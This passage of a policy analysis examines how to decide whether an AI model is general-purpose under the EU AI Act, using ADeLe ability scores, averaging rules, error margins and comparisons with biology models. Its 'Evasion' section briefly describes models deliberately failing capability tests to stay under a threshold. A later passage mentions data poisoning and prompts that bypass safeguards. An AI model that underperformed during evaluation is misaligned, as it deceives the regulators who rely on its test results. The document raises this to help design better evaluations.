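| Capability | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Spread | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Average learning efficiency | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The last row assumes an efficiency of 1 on every kind of programming and 0 on everything else, with equal value for each kind of task. The first evaluator would report a narrow model, and the second would report one that can do more than half of the work on the list. But the spread makes the model look less general on the longer list, because a system whose success doesn't depend on difficulty has its largest spread when it solves half of the tasks.

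Neither evaluator has made a mistake. Programming is one occupation, but finding security flaws and simulating bridges require different knowledge. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the grouping of questions can determine which of two agents looks more even. Their metric doesn't require named domains, but someone still has to decide how many questions of each kind to include in the test. Under Chollet's formula, an evaluator could cancel the effect of splitting programming by giving its six parts less weight. The choice of weights would then determine the result, and Chollet says that the value of one range of tasks over another is entirely subjective.

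ADeLe avoids part of this problem. As the Llama example showed, copying hard questions changes a model's average score but not its ability scores. However, adding different questions at the same demand level can change the ability scores. For example, ADeLe's scale for knowledge of formal sciences covers both mathematics and computer science. If half of the level 3 questions on that scale were about programming and half were about mathematics, the programming model would get 50% of them right, which suggests an ability of about 3. If six-sevenths were about programming, it would get 86% right and its estimated ability would be higher. An ability score is independent of the mix of questions only if questions with the same demands are about equally hard for the model, which is often not the case for a specialist model.

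A measure of breadth also depends on how many scales are counted. ADeLe has 16, leaving out the ratings for unusualness and length, and Zhou and colleagues arrange them in eight broad groups. A model that reaches level 3 on all five knowledge scales and no others has reached that level on 31% of the scales but in only 13% of the groups. The researchers split several of the original abilities after discussing which distinctions were worth making, and they describe the list as open to extension. Predictive accuracy doesn't determine the right number, because they could predict success about as well with only six of the ratings.

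Still, choosing among a few abilities leaves much less room for argument than choosing among countless tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the method assumes all cognitive tasks share common ground, so a moderate number of abilities may be enough to describe them. If so, an evaluator who split programming into 100 tasks would find the same few demands in all of them, and the longer list would not make the model appear broader. The predictions on new benchmarks give this assumption some support, since the demand levels still helped predict performance on questions from sources that the program had never seen. But all 20 benchmarks consist of written questions with answers that a language model can check. A model that operates software for days, or controls a robot, may depend on abilities that ADeLe has no scale for.

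## Turning ability scores into a legal yes or no

Under the EU's AI Act, a model either is general-purpose or is not, so even a complete set of ability scores would not settle its status without a rule for converting them into a yes or no. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a 2022 proposal by Moës under which the EU would list distinct tasks and set how many of them make a system general-purpose. The institute points out that a count alone would include too many systems, since even a crude autocomplete program can attempt many kinds of writing.

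Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, use abilities instead of a task list. All four researchers had also worked on ADeLe. Like Hobbhahn and colleagues, they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (2025), which reports that its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines. Their method has four steps:

1. Decide exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use, such as web search or a calculator.
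2. Exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, as speech or as worked examples.
3. Measure the model's ability in four domains, using ADeLe's demand levels.
4. Combine the scores into a single measure of generality and compare it with a cut-off.

The four domains are attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14 that also includes planning, navigation and understanding other minds, and they accept that a different selection may be defensible. They leave the official cut-off to the authorities, but they try several values on 15 language models and describe 4.0 as a good match for what regulators expect of "competent" performance.

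### Which models reach 4.0

The table shows the average ability of nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Average ability | Reaches 4.0? | Reasons at length before answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | No | No |
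| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | No | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |

Burden and colleagues write that a cut-off of 4.0 captures models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But by their own figures, GPT-4o falls short by 0.1, and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in 2024, falls short by more. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from a much larger one passes.

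Using 4.0 as the sole test of generality would have an odd legal result. *Checkmate* (2025), a study of ways to save a model's state during training, gives Meta's training compute for the Llama model as 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculates almost the same figure with its own formula. That is three and a half times the compute at which regulators presume systemic risk. But the duties for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so Meta would have neither those duties nor the ordinary ones, while the maker of a model with about a thirtieth as many parameters would have to publish a summary of its training data.

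For small models, the ability test is much stricter than the Commission's compute test. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates that Meta used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama 3.2 3B and 5.4 × 10²² FLOP to train the 1B version, so only the 3B model is over the Commission's line for general-purpose models. The 3B model has an average ability of 2.35 and the 1B model has 1.61. A cut-off of 2.0 would also separate them, but 4.0 excludes both by a wide margin.

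Every model that reaches 4.0 reasons at length before it answers, and the test conditions helped these models. In the ADeLe study, which produced the scores, Zhou and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens per question and limited the rest to 2,000. The choice of domains probably helped the distilled models too. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size and that distilled models have less of it, but none of the framework's four domains is knowledge. If the average included ADeLe's five knowledge scales, the 14-billion-parameter model might well lose its lead over Llama 3.1 405B.

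### What an average can hide

Burden and colleagues consider three ways to average the domain scores. Take an invented specialist with abilities of 5, 5, 5 and 1:

arithmetic mean = (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4.0

geometric mean = (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 3.3

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5

The arithmetic mean lets the three strong abilities make up for the weak one. The other two means pull the result towards the lowest score, the harmonic mean most of all. Burden and colleagues also consider counting how many domains reach the cut-off, and suggest that three out of four might be enough, because even the best models have occasional weaknesses. Here is how the specialist compares with a model whose ability is 3.9 in every domain, if the cut-off is 4.0.

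| Rule | Specialist (5, 5, 5, 1) | Even model (3.9 in all four) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.0, passes | 3.9, fails |
| Geometric mean | 3.3, fails | 3.9, fails |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5, fails | 3.9, fails |
| Three of four domains | 3, passes | 0, fails |
| All four domains | 3, fails | 0, fails |

Two of the five rules would classify the specialist as general and the even model as narrow, the reverse of what most people would say. None of the rules classifies both correctly at this cut-off. At a cut-off of 3.5, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the all-four rule would.

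The three means belong to one family, in which a single exponent, *p*, controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

mean = ((*s*₁^*p* + ... + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest single score as *p* falls without limit. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the formula to published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains. The arithmetic mean was 58%, but the geometric mean was 16% and the harmonic mean 0%, largely because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories.

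A single zero score should make the geometric mean zero. It came out at 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth to keep the formula working. A floor 10,000 times higher would still be tiny, but it would raise the result to roughly 40%. A law that used the geometric mean would therefore have to specify the floor too.

Burden and colleagues recommend the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest option and the choice made little difference in their sample. At cut-offs of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, each of the 15 models fell into the same category whichever of the three means was used. But those models have fairly even abilities, so the three means give similar scores. The choice matters when abilities are uneven, as they are likely to be in a narrow system.

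A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a domain. The framework's suggested rule counts passes out of four, but its charts count them out of six, because verbal comprehension and verbal expression have separate scales, as do logical and quantitative reasoning.

### A sample without narrow systems

All 15 systems in the sample are language models that can attempt a wide range of tasks, though they do some of them badly. The sample includes no narrow systems such as chess engines, transcription models or music generators, so the results rank general systems by ability but don't show that the framework can tell a general system from a narrow one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, would fail to meet even a cut-off of 3.0, the lowest that Burden and colleagues discuss in detail, although people used it for essays, recipes, translation and code.

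The second step excludes most narrow systems before anyone measures anything. A chess engine, a weather model and the Commission's transcription model all cannot take an instruction to summarise a contract. This filter is sensible, easy to apply and hard to dispute in obvious cases, but it gives no score, and Burden and colleagues report no trial of it.

The second step also leaves the difficult cases unresolved. The Commission's music model takes instructions in words, such as a request for a sad waltz, and a model trained only on code may accept instructions for any program. Deciding whether those are instructions for "flexible tasks" is much the same as deciding whether the models can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which the framework was meant to settle. RTR, the Austrian telecommunications regulator, says that classification models can also be general-purpose under the Act,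 but the second step would exclude any classifier that cannot take instructions, however many kinds of thing it can recognise.

If the music model gets past the second step, an evaluator has to test its logical reasoning through songs. Burden and colleagues say that tests should suit a model's form of output, and that some forms are too limited to show ability in any domain. ADeLe contains only text questions, so someone would have to write new tests for music models and for the image generators that the Commission presumes to be general-purpose.

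A better trial would include specialists that do follow instructions, such as models trained only for programming, legal drafting or mathematical proof. A programming model might do well in three or four of the domains, because programming questions can require attention, abstraction and logic as well as arithmetic. If it scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, any cut-off on the average that excluded the programming model would also exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo.

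### Competence and the one person in 10,000

A cut-off of 4.0 means little unless we know what a model at that level can do. Burden and colleagues propose tying the scales to human performance, so that one person in 10^*l* can solve a task at level *l*. One person in 10,000 could then solve a level 4 task, compared with one in 1,000 under the original ADeLe study's rule of thumb. The next table applies the proposed conversion to the 15 models, but their scores come from the original scale and could change once that scale is tied to human results.

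| Cut-off | People who can solve a task at this level | Models that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

Elsewhere, Burden and colleagues mention "a human-normed score of 50%" as a possible cut-off, without defining it. If it means the ability to solve tasks that half of all people can solve, it is the same as the 0.3 in the first row. Every model passes that cut-off, including Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model that often repeated the question instead of answering it.

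A cut-off between 1 and 2 seems closer than level 4 to the ordinary meaning of "competently", and to what legislators apparently had in mind. Level 4 could be right for specialised work, since very few people can land an airliner, yet an ordinary airline pilot does it competently. But the framework measures abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as understanding a text or finding the relevant fact in it. Someone at level 4 does this better than 9,999 people in 10,000, and competent bookkeepers and translators are nowhere near that rare. Recital 98 of the Act also suggests a lower cut-off. It treats a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as a sign of significant generality, and Llama 3.2 1B, which is about that size, averages 1.61.

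Tying the scales to human performance is also hard. Confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a task would require testing about that many people, so Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating, or looking for experts who can solve the hardest ones. They note that the result depends on whom the model is compared with, since a scientific problem that most of the public can't solve may be routine for graduates.

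The conversion may also differ between abilities. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses published results from human tests, including the PISA school assessments, and has language models extrapolate from them to the world's population. For each scale, it estimates the multiple by which each level is rarer than the one below, rather than assuming that it is 10. A summary on the website Papernotes gives a multiple far above 10 for attention and close to 1 for comprehension. With a multiple of 1.5, about one person in five could solve a level 4 task, and with a multiple of 20 only one in 160,000 could. An average of the two scores would count level 4 the same on both scales.

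### Measurement error near the line

Burden and colleagues give no margins of error for their averages. If each domain score had a standard error of 0.3 (the typical distance between the measured and true values), and the errors in the four domains were unrelated, the average would have a standard error of 0.3 / √4 = 0.15. A model with a true average of 3.90 would have a 25% chance of scoring 4.0 or more, and one with a true average of 4.13 would have a 19% chance of scoring below 4.0. At a true average of 4.40, that chance would be well under 1%.

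The errors may well be related. A model that misreads the answer format will lose points in all four domains, and averaging won't correct that. In the worst case the standard error stays at 0.3, and the model at 3.90 has a 37% chance of passing. The answers from o1 and the distilled models also depend partly on chance, because Zhou and colleagues ran them on settings that allow random variation. A second run would have given slightly different scores.

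Raising the cut-off as models improve would add another source of error. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* extrapolates some scores beyond 5, the highest level in the ratings.

A regulator can deal with ordinary error by testing more thoroughly near the line. With a standard error of 0.15, a model that scores outside the range from 3.75 to 4.25 is unlikely to be in the wrong category, and one test is enough. For such screening, Zhou and colleagues offer a shorter battery with 6,179 questions instead of 16,108, which costs about a third as much and produces nearly the same profiles. GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter model would fall inside the range and take the full battery. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.73, would fall just outside it, so the range creates borderline cases too, but a mistake there is less serious if a company can still ask for the longer test.

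### The cost of each mistake

Wrongly including a model makes its developer write documentation and publish summaries that nobody needs, which is a nuisance for a large company and a burden for a small one. Wrongly excluding a model leaves the businesses that build on it without information about it. It also removes the duties for systemic risk, as the Llama example shows.

If a wrong inclusion costs *I*, a wrong exclusion costs *E*, and *p* is the probability that a model is general-purpose, a regulator who wants to minimise the expected cost should include the model when

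*p* > *I* / (*I* + *E*)

A model that scores 3.90 falls just under the cut-off of 4.0. If nothing else is known about it, the standard error of 0.15 implies a 25% chance that its true average is at least 4.0. The regulator should then include it if wrongly excluding it would do more than three times as much harm as wrongly including it. That ratio is probably much higher for a huge model with millions of users than for a university spin-off's first release, so no single cut-off suits both.

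### Evasion

Companies whose models score near the line have a reason to influence the result. Burden and colleagues warn that these companies could exploit small changes in performance near a cut-off, and recommend reworded questions and controlled tests with restricted access, partly to stop models from failing on purpose.

The simplest way for a maker to get a model under the threshold is to repeat the test. The model with a true average of 4.13 has a 19% chance of scoring below 4.0 on any one run. If its maker can run the test five times and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to about 66%. If the regulator requires all five results and averages them, the chance falls to about 3%, as long as the errors are independent from run to run.

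A developer could also suppress one ability, and how far it would have to fall depends on the rule. For a model that starts at 4.5 in all four domains, lowering one score to just under 4.0 is enough if all four must pass. That score would have to fall below 3.0 under the harmonic mean, 2.8 under the geometric mean and 2.5 under the arithmetic mean. If three passes are enough, the developer has to suppress two abilities. So the rules that best exclude a lopsided specialist are also the easiest to escape by making a general model look lopsided.

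Suppression matters less if the ability is gone, because customers lose it as well. It is evasion if the model suppresses the ability only during the test. Burden and colleagues mention a more legitimate way to narrow a general model, which is to use cryptography so that it works only inside one device or application. The model would keep its scores but could no longer end up in thousands of products.

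### Fixed rules and case-by-case standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what a duty requires, from standards, which leave much of that to whoever decides the case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Drivers can follow a speed limit without legal advice, but the limit is the same on an empty motorway at noon as on an icy one at night. Article 3(63) of the AI Act is a standard. The Commission's compute figure works much like a rule, though the standard can override it. The framework would replace the standard with a second rule.

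A rule is worth drafting when it will apply to many similar cases. Most AI models fit that description, since nobody needs a hearing to classify a large chatbot or a weather model. Disputed cases, such as a code model or a music generator, are fewer and less alike. For these, an official could treat ability scores as evidence, along with the range of products that use the model, and give reasons that a court can review. Companies would have less certainty, and some would have to wait for a decision. But the framework also offers less certainty than it seems to, because a regulator has to choose the domains, the average, the tools and the human population before calculating a score to compare with 4.0.

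Burden and colleagues designed their approach to last about two years. They advise regulators to publish their reasons for a cut-off and to recalibrate it as new models appear. Better tests are a good reason to recalibrate, but the release of better models is not, at least for this category. GPT-4o did not become narrower when OpenAI released o1, and the Act compares models with the most advanced ones only when it defines systemic risk.

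The same difficulty arises when one company adapts another's model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the model's ability profiles before and after the adaptation. This would measure the change in behaviour, which the Commission's one-third compute rule only approximates. They too find it hard to say how large a change makes a new model.

### How British law classified octopuses and crabs

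British legislators faced a comparable problem in 2021, when they had to decide which invertebrates a new animal welfare law should cover. The government commissioned a review of whether cephalopods (including octopuses and squid) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters and shrimps) are sentient, meaning capable of feelings such as pain or pleasure. *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies.

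They used eight criteria, some about the nervous system and some about behaviour. They also graded their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from very low to very high, as the science site Refractor reports. The counts below come from two later papers on the same framework, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* and a review of cephalopods by Schnell and colleagues.

| Animals | Criteria met, out of 8 | Evidence of sentience |
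|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish and squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

A cut-off at five criteria would have protected octopuses and crabs but not squid or lobsters. The reviewers advised against such a cut-off. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* explains that no group had clearly failed any criterion. Criteria went unmet for lack of evidence, and scientists have barely studied some of the animals, such as shrimps. The government accepted the advice and confirmed on 19 November 2021 that it would extend the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all cephalopods and all decapods, according to the London School of Economics announcement *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

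The graded evidence informed a yes-or-no decision without any score becoming the legal test. The law covers groups that a biologist can recognise on sight, so nobody has to count criteria to decide whether it covers a particular lobster. Regulators could use ability scores in a similar way. They could test a broad sample of AI systems, including narrow ones, to find out which easily recognised types are general, and then write the law around those types. The Commission's combination of compute and language output already has this form, but the Commission chose it without such tests.

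Two differences limit the comparison. First, the reviewers had good reason to give nautiluses the benefit of the doubt, because better evidence could take decades to collect. But an evaluator can test an AI model within days, so if evidence is missing, someone who could have supplied it is usually at fault. Second, species change slowly, so what biologists learn about one octopus will hold for others for a very long time. But a developer can retrain a model next month, give it new abilities and sell it under the same name.

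## Which risks depend on breadth and which do not

A regulator has a reason to measure breadth only if broad models call for duties that narrow ones don't. One argument for such duties is that a general-purpose model has no intended use to test it against. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, also describes how a later change can undermine an earlier test. Researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores were about the same as those of more reliable models. A company that makes a model friendlier could therefore make it less reliable without seeing any sign of it in the scores.

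The lack of an intended use also weakens legal liability, which usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. The maker of a tenant-screening program knows that landlords will use it to choose tenants, and can foresee that it might discriminate. Wang and colleagues point out that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, and that the law seldom blames the makers of general tools for what other people do with them. A telephone manufacturer, for example, would not usually be liable for a robbery planned by phone. If courts are poorly placed to deal with the harm afterwards, the case for imposing duties before release is stronger.

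Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Programs that screen tenants, borrowers and job applicants raise similar questions about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. The uses of a chatbot model have so little in common that a rule covering all of them would leave out most of what makes each one risky.

The second argument for regulating breadth is that faults spread. A few models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can affect all these products at once. But how far a fault spreads depends on how many products use the faulty part, and a narrow part can be just as common. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of SHA-256, a procedure that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint.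 Virtually all complex modern software relies on it. Many companies are more likely to build on a broad model, but a regulator worried about shared faults could directly count the products that use each model or part.

Abilities can also combine in ways that nobody planned. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now converse in plain language, operate specialist biology software and control laboratory equipment. Someone who couldn't use the software themselves might get an agent to run it, although there is little research on how much difference this makes. Narrow models can be combined too. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) notes that one biological model's output is often a suitable input for another, so a set of narrow models may do far more than any one of them. Testing models one at a time would miss these combined abilities, whether the models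 were broad or narrow.

### Whether specialised systems are easier to make safe

El-Mhamdi and colleagues go further and argue that generality makes AI systems less secure. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks. Developers usually achieve this with very large models, which are harder to protect. The leading way to keep training data private is to add a little random noise to every parameter during training, so a model with more parameters needs more noise. The main defence against malicious training data is to remove examples that look unusual. In a model with a huge number of parameters, legitimate examples differ so much from one another that malicious ones don't stand out. A model that accepts longer inputs also gives attackers more room to write prompts that bypass its safeguards.

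These arguments are about size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that a system can have trillions of parameters and still be specialised if it offers few services to outsiders. A system that only recommends videos could be larger than a chatbot and, by these arguments, harder to protect.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument about data is more closely tied to breadth. Developers who want a wide range of abilities collect text from all over the internet, where private or malicious items are hard to find. But a narrow recommendation system also learns from millions of strangers, and they themselves complain that fake accounts have gained enormous influence over what such systems show people. A language model trained only on carefully checked textbooks could be fairly broad without having this problem.

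There is also a statistical argument for generality, based on a result called Stein's paradox. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated quantities can expect a smaller total error by estimating them together than separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result doesn't account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Both replies are fair, but they show only that generality has drawbacks as well as benefits.

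Their best argument comes from software engineering. Engineers divide a complex system into modules and give each one only the access it needs, which limits the damage from a fault in any one of them. A module that drafts replies to emails doesn't need permission to send them or to read the rest of the computer's files. This is good advice, but it applies equally to a general-purpose model, which an engineer can put in a module without internet access. And if a company joins fifty specialised modules into one product, the product is general by their definition, even though it is built the way they recommend.

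Specialisation can make a system easier to check, because a developer can state exactly what it should do. SHA-256 is specified exactly, so researchers have been able to study it for decades. But many narrow tasks are hard to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give translation and content recommendation as examples, and nobody has written down exactly what makes a translation correct.

They also object that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on eyes than an eye surgeon has. But a family doctor may treat a mild eye infection and may not operate on eyes, because surgery is dangerous in untrained hands. The comparison therefore supports basing rules on how dangerous a task is and how well the system does it, much more than on the system's breadth.

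### Specialist biology models

Specialised systems do not seem to be safer in practice, judging by biological AI tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the highest-performing tools were both. The number of tools is also growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

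Most of this work is meant to help people, for example by speeding up vaccine design. Hopkins worries that the same models might make the worst biological attacks or accidents more severe, whereas chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. Halstead had already argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) that these tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and would probably need their own policy.

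The size of the hazard today is disputed. Bengio and colleagues report that a biological model has designed a substantially modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. They also report that AI-generated designs often fail and have to be tested in a laboratory. Some researchers think current tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, because materials, equipment and practical skill are still hard to obtain.

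ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. The models learned to fill in missing parts of a protein's chemical sequence, its three-dimensional shape or a description of its function, much as a chatbot model learns to fill in missing words. A scientist can enter some of a protein's properties and have the model supply the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. They call this a subjective judgement based on the model's documentation.

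They also conclude that ESM3 is outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because its output is not language in the sense of the European Commission's test. On compute, they write that even the smallest version, which anyone can download, is far above the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, at 1.07 × 10²⁴. This seems to be a mistake. They give the small version 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, so the Commission's formula yields

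6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The developer would have had to go through the data more than 15 times to reach even 10²³. Hopkins attributes the figure of about 10²⁴ to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own filtered service. The error matters because Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language requirement. The rules would then cover the largest version, but the downloadable one, which worries them most, would probably still be below the compute threshold.

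Other definitions of generality give a different answer. Bengio and colleagues count the biological models AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology. ESM3 would probably also qualify under Wang and colleagues' definition, which emphasises training by self-supervision and for no particular task. As with programming, it is unclear whether predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein are one kind of task or two.

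Under the AI Act, whether a model counts as narrow or general determines whether anyone has to test it for biological risks. Legislators seem to have had biology in mind, since the criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, as RTR notes. But the Commission cannot apply those criteria to a model it regards as narrow.

Hopkins proposes two ways around this. The Commission could decide that protein sequences are a language, or it could use its override for models that fail the test but are exceptionally general. The first stretches the Commission's reasoning, which fits human language much better than protein sequences. The second requires someone to count the distinct tasks in protein science. Hopkins prefers general guidance to case-by-case decisions, because case-by-case decisions would miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office.

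Qureshi and colleagues favour having the Commission designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines, but they also describe a more direct solution. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer, but regulators could then assess what harm a model might do without first deciding how broad it is.

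The United States briefly had such a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models, but only 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The largest ESM3 model would have exceeded the lower threshold about tenfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes as part of a largely hands-off approach to AI. The lower threshold was only a proxy for danger, since a model of harmless plant proteins can use as much compute as a more dangerous one. But officials could apply it by looking at the training data, without measuring generality.

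More recent proposals also treat biology separately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, suggests that regulators could identify the riskiest biological tools, require their makers to assess the risks, and give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and companies that manufacture DNA.

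The last of these controls doesn't depend on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer used ESM3, a chatbot or no AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how American policy has moved from voluntary screening towards executive and legislative action, with support from both parties and the industry, though gridlock in Congress could still prevent a binding law. Screening cannot replace all duties on developers, because it works only against threats that require someone to order DNA.

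### Broad models with little hazard

Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, presents the opposite problem. It was trained with enough compute for the Commission to presume that it is general-purpose, and people can use it to chat, summarise or translate. But its average ability in Burden and colleagues' sample was less than half that of OpenAI's o1. Because it fails many difficult questions, it is unlikely to give expert-level help with a weapon, though this is an inference from its scores rather than the result of a safety test. The inference is consistent with early experiments on older chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that these mostly found little or no effect on people's ability to carry out tasks related to biological weapons, but the experiments were small and the models are now long out of date.

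The AI Act deals reasonably well with small models like this one. Meta has to document the model but doesn't have the extra duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The Act can therefore identify a broad model that poses no serious hazard, but it can't identify a narrow model that does.

### Harm that grows with the number of users

Even a weak model can do harm if enough people use it, even if none of them has bad intentions. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, focuses mainly on bias. For example, a chatbot might tend to argue against regulating AI when users raise the subject. If it changes the mind of one user in 1,000, it changes five minds among 5,000 users and 5,000 minds among 5 million.

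Röttger and colleagues think such harms are less severe than those from the most capable models but are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how widely people use chatbots, without measuring the effect. Experiments give the idea some support. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated text can be as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a chatbot wrote doesn't count, because if it did, nearly everyone online would be within reach of every major model. Under their proposal, companies that offer access to a model would report each month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests, and a regulator would add up the numbers. They reject download counts because these don't show how many people use a model,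 and surveys because few people know which version they are using.

Suppose 3 million people use a model on its maker's website and 2,000 customers connect their own software to it. One of those customers runs a tutoring app with 500,000 users. The model's maker counts 3,002,000 users. If the app's owner also has to report, the total rises to 3,502,000. That total counts the owner's account once more than it should, but it is much closer to the true number of users.

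Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies might have to report once they have thousands of users, and that reach might become relevant to systemic risk once a model has millions. The AI Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

Treating widely used models as systemic risks would have drawbacks. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it could distract regulators from more severe dangers and draw them into political disputes about what counts as bias. Some of the resulting duties, such as protecting a model against theft, would not make it less biased. A model's legal status could also change from month to month with its popularity.

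Like biological hazard, reach doesn't depend on breadth. A recommendation system that only chooses videos can influence what hundreds of millions of people see. But under the AI Act's rules for models, reach matters only if the model is general-purpose.

### Matching duties to risks

The table sorts four real systems by breadth and hazard, where hazard means the potential to help someone cause severe harm. It leaves out reach, which can be high or low in any of the four cells.

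| | Little hazard | Possible serious hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Stockfish, a chess engine | ESM3, 98-billion-parameter version |
| **Broad** | Llama 3.2 3B | Claude Opus 4 |

The two entries on the right reflect uncertainty, since nobody has shown that either model has enabled an attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons. ESM3 counts as narrow here because the Commission's test excludes it, though Bengio and colleagues would probably put it in the bottom row.

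Companies that build on a model need documentation from its maker mainly when the model is broad. A company that buys a chess engine can learn what it needs to know by playing chess against it, but a company that builds a medical product on Llama or Claude cannot test everything its customers might ask, so it needs to know what the model's maker has learned about the model's abilities and limits. ESM3 is narrower than Llama or Claude, but scientists can adapt it to enough different purposes that some documentation would be useful to them too.

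Copyright risk depends on what a developer used for training and whether the model can reproduce it, not on how broad or hazardous the model is. Wang and colleagues associate the problem with general-purpose AI because such models can produce text, images and video that resemble protected works. A model that learns from recordings and produces songs raises the same questions, but the Commission's hypothetical music model is exempt from the duty to have a copyright policy because it is narrow. A copyright policy would probably achieve very little for a protein model.

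The need for severe-harm safety testing depends on a system's hazard, so both systems on the right of the table should be tested. The tests would have to differ, because testers would learn nothing about ESM3 from questions written for a chatbot. Even among general-purpose models, the results are hard to compare. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Monitoring for bias, by contrast, makes most sense for the models with the most users, and it can begin after release, once the number of users is known.

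## Capability profiles in place of a single line

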